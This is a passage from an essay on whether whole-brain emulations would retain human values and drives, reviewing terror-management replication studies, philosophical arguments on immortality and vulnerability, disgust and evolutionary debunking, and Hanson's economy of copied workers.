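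The exclusions caused a larger dispute. Chew and Yap (2021) describe a reanalysis led by Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, with Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger. The team included only laboratories with at least 40 people per condition, arguing that the project's published plan had required this, and found the original effect. They also analyzed only the laboratories that had followed the experts' procedure.

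In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues compared ways of selecting the data. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In the table, a Bayes factor above 1 favors no effect over a positive effect of the same size in every laboratory.

| Data included | People | Estimated effect | Bayes factor for no effect |
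|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | 2,211 | 0.01 | 10.3 |
| Main analysis by Klein's team | 1,544 | 0.02 | 5.4 |
| Chatard's selection | 699 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Chatard's selection, white and born in the US | 378 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Chatard's selection, also strongly identifying as American | 225 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The estimate rises as the selection gets closer to the people whom the theory's supporters consider suitable, as one would expect if they were right. But it also becomes less certain, and a Bayes factor of 0.79 is hardly evidence either way. Of the 45 selections Hoogeveen and colleagues tried, only two favored an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

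### Later tests and corrected averages

Other large experiments also found no clear effect. Schindler, Reinhardt and Reinhard (2021), in *Defending one's worldview under mortality salience*, tried to avoid the weaknesses of earlier replications by first checking that their essays supported or opposed the participants' worldview. Across their three studies, the largest of which had 1,356 participants, the average effect was 0.09 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* tested 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online. Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023), in *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*, found no effect on the implicit ethnic bias of 895 Japanese adults.

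Treger and colleagues tried to build on the classic findings in five studies but could not reproduce them. In two of the studies, participants set bail for a prostitute, as the judges had. The researchers had not planned these studies as replications and recruited some participants online, where people may write about their death with less care.

Writing about death does seem to make people think about it slightly more, which is the first step in the theory. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 22 laboratories in which students wrote about either death or dental pain. The students then completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. That increase may be too small to change their values.

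However, thoughts of death were most accessible immediately after the writing task and less so after a delay. Researchers usually insert a delay because they believe people first suppress these thoughts, which then return and cause the defensive reaction. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that researchers added this explanation after the fact, to account for effects that appeared only after a delay.

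*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive attempt to correct the published average, analyzing between 643 and 825 studies. One statistical method gave an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations, and another gave an effect slightly below zero. The paper concluded that some of the effects are real but that many individual findings may not be. The average experiment had about 28 people per group, which gives only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.36. If that was the true effect, most experiments should have failed to detect it, so many failures probably remain unpublished.

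Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on a blog critical of this research, argues that Chen and colleagues were still too generous. It calculates that all of the significant results could be false positives. A later post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, attributes much of the disagreement between methods to a coding mistake. In a comparison of two groups, the statistic *F* is the square of the statistic *t*, but according to the blog, *F* was treated as *t* in Chen and colleagues' data. In the judges' experiment, for example, *F* was 4.70, so *t* was about 2.17, and confusing the two would more than double the apparent effect. After correcting the mistake, the blog puts the average effect at 0.12 or 0.17, depending on the method. Detecting an effect that small with 80% probability would take about 540 to 1,100 people per group.

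### Death, uncertainty or any threat

Even if the effect is real, thoughts of death may not be its cause. Treger and colleagues mention critics who doubt that death has a unique influence. Some think people defend their values whenever they feel uncertain, and others think many kinds of threat have the same effect. Supporters of terror management theory often use dental pain as a comparison because it is unpleasant but not deadly. This helps rule out discomfort as the cause, but it does less to rule out uncertainty, because most people know what a toothache is like.

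Some evidence supports a more general effect of threat. *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 134 samples with 369,525 people and found no reliable association between fear of death and conservatism. Reminders of death had a small effect, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.13, and people who perceived more threat tended to be more conservative. But the correlation with perceived threat could mean that conservatives notice more threats, and some of the research on bodily threat and conservatism has since failed to replicate.

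If people defend their values because they fear death, reliable backups should make an emulation less defensive. If uncertainty is the cause, backups could make an emulation more defensive if it was not sure whether the restored copy would really be the same person. Treger and colleagues designed their fifth study to compare death with uncertainty, but the reminder of death did not produce the usual effect.

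### What an emulated person could still fear

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that emulation would change what people fear about death without ending the fear. An emulation could lose its avatar in a car crash and continue in another. But someone could still delete or alter it, and war, political oppression or an economic crisis could threaten whoever maintained its hardware.

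Linssen and Lemmens expect emulations to see fewer of the deaths and illnesses that now remind people of their own mortality. But even with backups, a large disaster might leave only a ten-year-old copy of someone. Linssen and Lemmens also expect people to get used to each new level of safety and demand more. Terrorism frightens many people who are extremely unlikely to become its victims, and a computer virus could frighten emulations in the same way.

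Safety could even make death more frightening. Linssen and Lemmens quote Becker's argument that an accident that cost someone 900 years of life would be ten times as absurd as one that cost them 90, and therefore ten times as threatening. Simple arithmetic supports part of this. If the yearly risk of permanent deletion is *h* and never changes, an emulation can expect to live another 1/*h* years. Its expected loss from deletion each year is then:

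*h × 1/h = 1 year of life*

An emulated mind with a 1% chance of being deleted each year can expect to live about 100 years, and one with a 0.1% chance can expect about 1,000. In both cases the expected loss from a year's risk is about one year of life, so if fear were proportional to expected loss, making deletion ten times less likely would not reduce it.

Becker's argument is weaker for someone who cares less about the distant future. If they discount it at a rate *r*, the expected loss falls to *h / (h + r)*. At the 2.4% annual rate in Rogers's model of time preference, lowering the annual risk *h* from 1% to 0.1% cuts the expected loss from about three and a half months of life a year to about two weeks. A patient emulation would therefore have more to fear from deletion than an impatient one.

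Linssen and Lemmens also think people fear death partly because their bodies limit them. Choosing and changing avatars might relieve that feeling, but an emulation that could afford only a clumsy avatar might feel trapped every day. They mention a virtual reality study in which researchers told participants that a university would store their lookalike avatars for generations. When the researchers admitted they would not save the avatars, participants became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. Their anger may show how much people want something of themselves to survive, but it may also have been a reaction to being lied to.

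Linssen and Lemmens wrote before Many Labs 4 and cite the mortality-salience experiments as evidence that fear of death is pervasive. Their list of dangers does not depend on those experiments, because an emulation could be deleted whether or not terror management theory is right. They also expect death anxiety to keep driving people to create a lasting legacy, but that prediction is less secure.

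### If death became rare

Terror management theory treats death as inevitable, but whether an emulation's death was inevitable would depend on how its risk of dying changed over time. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the emulation would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years but would almost certainly die eventually. If the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, it would have about an 82% chance of never dying. Even then, it could not know when an attack might come or be sure of preventing it, so death would still have some of the features that are supposed to make it terrifying.

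The theory would therefore predict that emulations are more tolerant when little reminds them of death. They might also care less about nations, monuments and religions that promise a form of survival, because they would already have a more literal one. *A terror management analysis of the psychological functions of religion* (2010) reports that reminders of death strengthen belief in an afterlife, so a society with few such reminders might become less religious. After a well-publicized deletion, however, the theory would predict that emulations defend their values more strongly and punish offenders more harshly.

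The experiments give little reason to expect large swings. Suppose emulated jurors sentence someone for making illegal copies, and their sentences have a standard deviation of ten months. If news of a deletion had the effect found in Many Labs 4, it would add about three weeks to the average sentence. With Chen and colleagues' estimate of 0.36 standard deviations, it would add 3.6 months.

These experiments reminded some participants of death, but the control group, who thought about television or toothache, also knew they would die. A lifelong awareness of death could affect people's values even if a few minutes of writing about it does not. The failed replications therefore do not show that an emulation's values would stay the same once death was no longer certain, but they leave very little evidence that its values would change.

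## Philosophical arguments about whether values need mortality and vulnerability

Laboratory experiments remind people of death for only a few minutes, and those people are still mortal. Some philosophers have instead asked what it takes to value something, and whether a being that could not die or be hurt could still value anything. If it could not, an emulation might keep all of the scanned person's circuits and memories and still find, after a few centuries, that courage or ambition no longer had any point.

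### Elina Makropulos and endless boredom

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that living forever would be unbearable. His main example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. In Williams's version, she is 342 years old and has been 42 for the last three centuries. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) note in *Immortality and Boredom* that the play seems to make her about five years younger.

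Someone who wants a tooth filled wants it only on the assumption that they will go on living. Williams called this a conditional desire. A parent's desire to see their daughter grow up is categorical, because it gives them a reason to go on living. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out Williams's argument as follows. Given enough time, people will either satisfy each of their categorical desires or lose interest in it. They will then have nothing to live for, like Elina, unless they develop new categorical desires. But with completely new desires, they would be so different from who they are now that they have no reason now to want that future for themselves.

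An example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan supports the last step. A 20-year-old has an illness that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them about 60 happy years, but they would hate the sports they now like, lose touch with their closest friends and make plans that would seem bizarre to them now. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate to take the treatment or refuse it.

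John Martin Fischer replies that Williams overlooked pleasures people can repeat. Climbing Everest may be worth doing only once, but people don't tire permanently of music, good meals or sex if they leave enough time in between. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add projects that are not about one's own experiences, such as curing diseases. New diseases keep appearing, so the work may never end. They suspect Williams thought of life as a library with a fixed number of books.

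The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that someone who had seen millions of great paintings could be tired of art even if the next painting was new. Such boredom depends partly on memory. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, argues that an experience feels repetitive only if the person remembers the earlier ones, so a favorite restaurant could seem new again after a few hundred years. An unedited emulation would forget as humans do. If designers gave it perfect recall, it would be more like the people Williams imagined, who forget nothing.

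Changes of character also seem less alarming when they are slow. Pereira and Timmerman cite David Benatar's point that young children have few of the desires they will have as adults, yet clearly have reason to grow up. If so, a 30-year-old would seem to have reason to reach 300. The philosopher Marya Schechtman replies that people can also lose their identity slowly, and someone might dread gradually becoming a political extremist. But that dread is a reason to avoid becoming an extremist rather than to avoid a long life.

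Williams therefore did not show that boredom is inevitable, but nobody has lived for 300 years, and people's opinions may reflect their temperament. Greene quotes Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine tiring of life and wondered whether Williams was "more easily bored than I". The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view, in which a few people might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That bet would be reckless for someone who could never die. But Elina could stop taking the elixir, and a bored emulation could ask to be shut down, although it would be much worse off if the owner of its hardware refused.

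### Scheffler on limited time

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler agrees that immortality would be undesirable, but for different reasons. In *The Afterlife* (2012), Scheffler describes valuing something as more than believing it is valuable. Someone who values a friendship also feels happy or worried depending on how it is going, considers those feelings appropriate, and treats the friend's needs as reasons to act. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that people value things this way because their lives are limited, and that immortals might hardly have values at all.

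Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, answer Scheffler's main points, including his claim that a life needs stages, such as youth and old age, which get their meaning from their place between birth and death. They argue that nobody experiences their life as a completed series of stages, because people grow up gradually and death usually interrupts several projects at once.

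Scheffler also thinks that ideas such as harm, risk and safety depend on the possibility of death. But an immortal could permanently lose someone's affection, and Oskam and Buben argue that this could be worse for them than for a mortal, because they would have to live with it forever.

Scheffler's most important point is that people have to decide what matters because they don't have time for everything. With endless time, they could write a novel this century and raise a family in the next. Oskam and Buben reply that some opportunities would still expire. For example, nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have ended, and a sister who needs help this week will not need it in 200 years.

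Greene adds that immortals might still prefer good things to come sooner. An unedited emulation probably would, since it would inherit at least some human impatience. Suppose its life is equally good every year and never ends, and it discounts the future by 2.4% a year, the rate in Rogers's model of time preference. The share of the life's present value that lies in the first hundred years is:

*1 − exp(−0.024 × 100) ≈ 91%*

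The emulation would therefore care a great deal about how it spent its first century. Without any such preference, it could face what the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". If its savings kept growing, it would always do better to wait another year, and so would never spend them.

Greene also quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who observes that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, though they hardly understand that they will die. This is good evidence that people can value things without being aware that they are mortal. Scheffler could reply that children learn what to value from adults who know they will die. But an unedited emulation would also remember learning its values from such adults.

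Scheffler assumes that a being either dies or cannot possibly die, and an emulation with backups would fit neither description well. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish true immortality from medical immortality, which protects people from disease and aging but not from accidents. They cite an estimate that medically immortal people would live 5,775 years on average, which implies a yearly risk of death of about 0.017%. An emulation with good backups would similarly have much more time than people do now, but it could not count on having time for everything.

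Other people's survival may matter more to an emulation's values than its own mortality. Scheffler asks what people would do if they knew an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after their own death. Much of their work, such as cancer research, might seem pointless. Yet most people who expect no personal afterlife still find plenty to care about. Scheffler concludes that people's values depend more on humanity's survival than on their own. Susan Wolf disagrees, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Death and the Afterlife*. She thinks people would be shaken at first but should eventually "snap out of it", because they could still create beauty and help each other. Neither view gives much comfort to an emulation left running alone, and Scheffler himself would rather die than be the last human on Earth.

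### Gods with nothing to lose

Martha Nussbaum's argument in *Mortal Immortals*, a chapter of *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), is about vulnerability as well as death. She compares human beings with the gods of Greek myth. Achilles is brave because he can die in battle, and a god who fights beside him risks much less. Sharing food is less generous if nobody can starve. The gods have lovers and children but cannot die for them, so their love seems lighter and more playful than human love. Greene quotes Nussbaum's conclusion that removing all human limits, and mortality in particular, would bring about "the death of value as we know it".

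But the myths also include Prometheus, an immortal who is brave and generous. He steals fire for humanity, and Zeus chains him to a rock where an eagle eats his liver every day. He cannot die, but he has a great deal to lose. Courage seems to require the risk of something terrible, but not necessarily death.

An emulation could also lose things it cares about. A New York Review of Books discussion of Nussbaum's work on Greek ethics names love, friendship and attachment to property as parts of a happy life that depend on luck. They would depend on luck for an emulation too. The table gives examples of what it could still risk or give up.

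| Value | Human example | Possible example for an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Entering a burning house to save someone | Testifying against the company that runs its hardware |
| Generosity | Sharing food during a famine | Giving away computing time and running at half speed |
| Friendship | Telling a friend a damaging secret | Giving a friend access to its memories |
| Ambition | Spending ten years on a novel that may fail | The same |

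Backups would not undo most of these losses. An emulation betrayed by a friend could restore itself from yesterday's copy and forget the betrayal, but the friend would still be disloyal. *Comments on Nussbaum* cites Nagel's example of someone betrayed behind their back. Nagel thinks the betrayal can be bad for that person even if they never learn of it or suffer any consequences.

Some acts would mean less, however. An emulation that sent a robot body into a burning house might risk only the robot and an afternoon of memories. People would be grateful but would have less reason to call the act brave. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote a similar worry from the philosopher Todd May, who thinks friendships between immortals would matter less because friends could sacrifice less for each other. This seems right for friends who could restore everything they gave up, but it does not apply to an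 emulation that gave its savings to a friend and so had to stop running for ten years.

Pereira and Timmerman note that Nussbaum was no longer a strict opponent of immortality by 2013, when she published a chapter subtitled *Incomplete Arguments and False Consolations*. Her original argument is more convincing about vulnerability than about death. A being that could lose nothing it cared about would have no use for courage, but an emulation that cared about someone else could lose that person even if it could not die itself.

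### Feeling without a body at risk

An emulation could talk about loss without feeling anything. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio connect feeling with keeping the body alive. A living body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and many other conditions within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. In their view, the mind learns how well this is going from feelings such as hunger and pain. A chess program has no such needs, so winning and losing make no difference to it.

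Man and Damasio propose building robots that are vulnerable. A robot with soft skin full of sensors could detect a tear in it, and would have to protect itself to keep working. They think such a machine could have something equivalent to feelings. If feeling requires a body whose survival is at stake, an emulation without one might report grief or joy without feeling either.

Functionalists disagree. They hold that a mental state depends on what causes it and how it affects behavior and other mental states, not on what it is made of. On this view, an exact emulation would keep the feelings because it would keep all of these relations. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behavior never changes,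 so they go on saying that their toothache hurts. If the pain disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded gradually, the person would insist that it was as bad as ever while hardly feeling it, despite otherwise thinking normally. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the pain would probably stay the same.

The philosopher John Searle had earlier objected that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. Functionalists can reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that simulated feeling may likewise be real feeling. Chalmers's thought experiment assumes that the chips copy everything that matters. An emulation that left out hormones or signals from the gut would not be exact, so it could lack some feelings even if functionalism were true.

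Man and Damasio want to build feeling robots, so they don't think feeling requires flesh and blood. They disagree with functionalists about whether a system must have something at stake in order to feel. Vulnerability may have been necessary for feelings to evolve without being necessary for each feeling now. Suppose a treatment made someone's body indestructible while they had a headache, but left their nerves and brain unchanged. It would be strange if the headache stopped the moment their survival was guaranteed. Man and Damasio could reply that the headache still comes from a real body with conditions to regulate. But an emulation could also have conditions to regulate, if it stopped running whenever its simulated blood sugar fell too low.

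If Man and Damasio are right, designers who made an emulation completely safe might also make it unable to suffer, but on a functionalist view it could still be in agony. Ignoring its complaints because it had no body to protect would be a serious moral risk.

### Disgust as a source of wisdom

The bioethicist Leon Kass defended disgust as a moral guide in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning published soon after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but held that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that people cannot fully put into words. Most people are horrified by incest between a father and his adult daughter, even if she consents, and by eating human flesh. Kass thought that anyone who demanded a complete argument against either had already lost sight of something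 important, and that revulsion at cloning was a similar warning.

People have also been revolted by interracial marriage, and Kass conceded that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. So anyone who relies on revulsion needs a way to tell wisdom from prejudice. If they test it by harm or consent, then that test, rather than revulsion, mostly determines what counts as wrong. Kass's best answer is that people may notice a wrong before they can explain it. That is a good reason to stop and look for an explanation, but it only weakly supports keeping a ban if nobody ever finds one.

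In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), Nussbaum argues that disgust is a poor basis for law because it centers on a wish to avoid contamination, especially by things that remind people that they are animals who decay and die. People often try to distance themselves from their own animal nature and mortality by treating other groups as dirty, as anti-Semites have done with Jews. Nussbaum has more confidence in indignation because it concerns harm, and people can discuss whether harm has occurred.

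The philosopher Daniel Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from the evolution of disgust. In *Yuck!* (2011), he argues that disgust combines two older defenses, one against poisonous food and one against parasites, and later came to support social rules and divisions between groups. False alarms about germs usually do little harm, but when the same system responds to a group of people, its false alarms can do great harm. Kelly therefore gives disgust no moral authority, even when the thing that disgusts us is wrong.

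Kass could reply that a faculty can become useful for something it did not evolve to do. People did not evolve to do algebra, for example, but they can get it right. However, they can check their algebra by another method, whereas Kass thinks revulsion is most valuable where no complete argument is available.

An emulation might still find incest and cannibalism revolting, but some of Kass's concerns would apply more directly to its own existence. His worry that cloning treats people as products could also apply to a company that ran a thousand copies of someone. Nussbaum's account suggests another danger, that emulations that no longer aged or fell ill might come to see biological people as dirty and decaying, and treat them worse for it. If passing disgust affects moral judgment as little as the larger experiments indicate, that mistreatment would more likely come from a shared belief about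 biological people than from moments of nausea.

### Debunking disgust and pain

Kelly's objection to disgust resembles what philosophers call an evolutionary debunking argument. The first premise of such an argument is that people make a judgment because making it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The second is that making it would have helped them whether or not the judgment was true. Together, they imply that people are not justified in believing the judgment unless they have some other reason for it.

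The philosopher Peter Singer used this kind of argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer argues that human ancestors could attack each other only at close range, so people evolved a strong emotional response to pushing someone but not to pulling a switch. He thinks this difference has no moral importance, so he sets aside the intuition against pushing and keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he thinks has a more rational basis.

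Suppose people condemn a man for eating his dead dog only because avoiding carcasses protected their ancestors from disease, and an emulation stops condemning him. The emulation may have given up a true belief, because debunking a belief shows only that it lacks support. Eating the dog might be wrong for a different reason, such as disloyalty to a companion.

Some judgments that help people avoid disease are also correct. Coughing in a stranger's face is wrong, for example, because it can make the stranger ill. An emulation that stopped condemning this among other emulations, which can't catch a disease from a cough, would be responding to a change in the facts rather than correcting an earlier mistake.

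How an emulation loses a judgment also matters. If it thinks about the dog and concludes that nobody was harmed, it has a reason for changing its mind. If a technician weakens its disgust, or the feeling fades from lack of practice, the cause of the new judgment is as unrelated to moral truth as natural selection was. The emulation would still need to check whether its old judgment was right.

The philosopher Sharon Street applied debunking much more widely in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, so realists have to explain how that influence relates to the truth. If there is no relation, people would have reached the truth only by luck, which Street compares to setting out for Bermuda and letting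 the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists can say instead that evolution favored people who recognized the truth, but a simpler explanation is that parents who believe they should look after their children tend to have more surviving descendants, whether or not the belief is true.

The same reasoning applies to pain. An animal that tries to avoid burns is more likely to survive than one that does not. Evolution would therefore have led people to think pain is bad even if it were not. If this kind of origin is enough to discredit moral disgust, it seems to discredit the belief that pain is bad too. Singer needs that belief because, without it, it is hard to explain why suffering matters.

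One reply is that people have better evidence about pain. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, argues that a severely painful experience gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way. Disgust at old milk is a sign of germs, which may not be there. Someone with a terrible toothache doesn't need to infer anything from it, because they object to the toothache itself. The same reasoning implies that disgust is bad for the person who feels it, since nausea is unpleasant even when the milk is safe.

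Street replies that lobotomy patients could still feel pain without minding it, so the sensation alone may not be what is bad. If pain is bad because people mind it, its badness depends on their attitudes, as Street believes. If it is bad whether or not they mind it, realists again have to explain how evolution led people to that truth. Rachels could insist that minding pain shows people something real about it, which is plausible but very close to what Street asks realists to prove.

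In Street's view, things do matter, and they matter because someone values them. If an emulation stopped minding a smell, the smell would no longer be bad for it, and the change would neither make nor correct a mistake. Pain would still be bad for a biological patient who hated it, even if no emulation could feel pain. But on her view, whether the emulation had a reason to help would depend on what it still cared about. If it had lost all concern for others, and nothing else it valued gave it a reason to help, Street could call it cruel but could not say that it had overlooked a fact.

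## Which drives a society of emulations would keep, edit or select

An engineer who can run a copied brain can also change it, for example by weakening its response to pain. A company that owns several versions of a mind can choose which one to copy a million times. A society of emulations could therefore end up with different drives from those of the people scanned, even if few individual minds changed. Arguments about these changes concern both which would be improvements and which would spread regardless.

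### The evolutionary optimality challenge

The human brain is so complex that attempts to improve it often backfire. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) therefore ask why, if a change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) update the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* and describe three kinds of good answer.

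One is altered tradeoffs, meaning that conditions have changed since the trait evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A treatment that increased mental energy but burned more calories could have been dangerous for a hunter-gatherer, but many people who now have plenty of food would welcome it.

Evolutionary incapacity means that natural selection could not produce a trait, or has not had time to. No animal could evolve a titanium skeleton. Selection can also fail to produce a trait because every small step toward it does harm. Losing the appendix might have helped human ancestors, but people with small appendices get appendicitis more often, so shrinking it gradually would have done harm. Even useful mutations spread slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of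 a population to half of it, or roughly a quarter of a million years.

Value discordance means that people want things that do not help them leave descendants. Contraception is the clearest example. Anxiety, jealousy and despair may have helped people survive and reproduce, but people have good reason to want less of them.

Whether to change a trait depends on how well researchers can explain it. If they have no plausible explanation, Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution. Drugs that reduce sleep are an example, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. If the best explanation implies that the trait is still useful, the change will probably fail or backfire. If several explanations compete, going ahead is risky, though more research can improve the odds. If researchers can convincingly explain why people would not have evolved a real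 improvement, they have good reason to go ahead, but the change could still have side effects.

It is easy to find a tradeoff that has changed for an emulation, since moving from a body to a computer is a far greater change than moving from the savannah to an office. Finding out what else a drive does is harder. Backups make mistakes less serious, because an emulation could return to its earlier state if an edit went wrong. But someone would have to notice the mistake, and an emulation that had become slightly less loyal to its friends might not think anything was wrong.

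### Applying the challenge to pain

A soft body needs pain to protect it. The children with *SCN9A* mutations, who could not feel pain, bit their own tongues. An emulation whose virtual avatar could not be damaged would not need this protection, so the tradeoff changes.

Value discordance, the difference between what evolution selected for and what people value, also applies to pain. An animal that could switch off its pain at will might walk on a broken leg, so natural selection is unlikely to have favored such a switch. But Bostrom and colleagues list freedom from severe or chronic pain among the things that may make a person's life go better.

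The pain system's other functions are mostly in the brain, which would not change if an avatar lacked the nerve endings that detect damage. But some brain regions that respond to pain are also active during grief and social rejection, so weakening those regions might make an emulation care less about losing a friend. Other possible side effects are memory lapses like Jo Cameron's and poorer judgment of other people's injuries.

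Pain could help protect emulations from some new dangers. An emulation with a robot body would still need a signal that makes it stop and check for damage. Designers could also connect the pain circuit to memory tampering, so that the emulation would feel pain when someone tried to alter its memories. This warning would be hard to ignore, but false alarms would hurt too, and the pain would be useless if the emulation couldn't stop the intruder.

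The ability to feel pain is also a danger to an emulation. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) warns that someone could torture an uploaded mind without leaving direct physical evidence. A thief who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working. An emulation that could not feel pain would be harder to coerce, though a thief could still isolate it or threaten its friends.

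A society of emulations can remove injury pain from members who live in unbreakable virtual bodies. Members in robot bodies should keep a warning signal, with a limit on how much it can hurt. The society should be very cautious about editing the brain regions that seem to make pain unpleasant, because Roger's case leaves it unclear which ones do.

The table applies the same questions to the other drives.

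| Drive | Danger lost | Other jobs | New danger it might serve | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Infection | Possibly helps groups punish rule-breakers | Malicious software, if designers gave it a smell | Weakening it is probably safe and would change moral judgment little |
| Fear | Bodily injury | Learning from danger, weighing losses, perhaps generosity | Theft, tampering and deletion | Unlearn particular fears but keep the circuit |
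| Impatience | Death before a reward arrives | Meeting urgent needs, avoiding broken promises | An owner who cuts off computing | Unclear, so start with small, reversible changes |

It is unclear whether a society of emulations would keep impatience, because there are several competing explanations for it. An emulation could safely become more patient if people are impatient because their ancestors often died young, but it might regret the change if they are impatient because other people break promises.

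### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson's 1994 essay describes how competition could change a society's values without anyone editing a mind. Suppose a contract lawyer has become an emulation. She will let someone copy her if the copy can earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy can borrow the money for its hardware and, because it already knows contract law, start work immediately, which lowers wages a little. Emulations that want a high income soon stop making copies, while those that would accept less continue. Wages end up near the lowest income at which any lawyer would still agree to a copy, and copies of that lawyer may make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

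This kind of selection could be very fast. If the number of emulations with a certain trait grew by 10% a month relative to the number without it, the trait would go from 0.01% of the population to half of it in about eight years. The mutation with a 0.1% advantage would take a quarter of a million years to spread as far.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on the scenario, Hanson expects emulations to "reject many of the values we hold dear." Most would earn just enough to pay for energy and hardware, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. But Hanson does not expect them to lose their human drives. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that they would inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", including desires that no longer had a function. An emulation could therefore keep its fear of snakes indefinitely if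 the fear did not interfere with its work.

Disease would disappear, and Hanson expects little suffering, because engineers could control both an emulation's surroundings and its brain. Something like aging might remain, even without a body. In Hanson's book, an emulation becomes less flexible with experience, until it can no longer learn skills that would pay for its computing. It then faces erasure, by its own choice or someone else's.

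Backups would give near immortality to those who could afford them, but most copies would be expendable. Hanson writes, "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well." Losing the last copy of a skilled mind would be a disaster, but erasing one of ten thousand would matter little to the economy.

Hanson also expects poverty to make emulations more conservative. He expects them to value religion, self-sacrifice, conformity and cleanliness more, although dirt could not infect them. The experiments on imagined invulnerability suggest the opposite, since they linked safety to less social conservatism. Those experiments were small, and Hanson's prediction relies on comparisons with poor farming societies, so neither is strong evidence. Both could also be right if the need for computing power replaced the fear of injury.

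Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson reasons from what people typically do, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. It argues that employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. If so, Hanson's predictions about friendship, religion or politics might be badly wrong. His argument that competition would change which drives are common would still hold, since the objection assumes the same kind of selection.

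### Copies that accept deletion

In 2010 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that competition would favor copies willing to be deleted. Groups of related copies, which he called superorganisms, could then pursue shared aims even when this meant deleting some of their members.

Employers could have a strong financial reason to prefer copies that are willing to end. If an employer needs four hours of legal work and hardware costs $1 an hour, a copy that agrees to end afterward costs $4 to run. A copy that insists on running forever costs $8,760 a year, which would take a fund of about $175,000 at 5% interest. If running costs are proportional to speed, the copy could retire at a thousandth of its working speed for about $175, but that is still more than 40 times the cost of the job.

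In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, a set of notes that draws on Hanson's book, Oesterheld expects strong selection against emulations that refuse to make short-lived copies. Those that remain would probably still want at least one copy to survive but might not mind much about the others. They could come to see the whole group of copies as what matters morally, much as some people care more about saving a species than about individual animals.

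This would greatly change the fear of death, but not because emulations were safer, since deletion would be common. An unedited emulation might also find deletion harder to accept than it expected. It could agree at nine in the morning to create a copy that would be deleted at five, but the copy could have the same human fear of death and change its mind at ten to five. Employers would then copy someone else. If they eventually had a workforce that accepted deletion calmly, that calm would be poor evidence that deletion was harmless, because they had selected the workers for it.

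Oesterheld's notes also cover values less related to death. Emulations that suffered little might care less about the suffering of others. Evidence from people who have never felt pain only partly supports this, since they can usually tell from a description how much an injury would hurt someone else. Emulations might care more about animals, because they would have no reason to farm them and so no need to justify farming. They might care less about wild nature if humans protect it mainly because they depend on it. Oesterheld, who expects more regulation than Hanson does, thinks such arguments should shift estimates by a few percentage points at most.

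### Whether a mind could stay sane without its body

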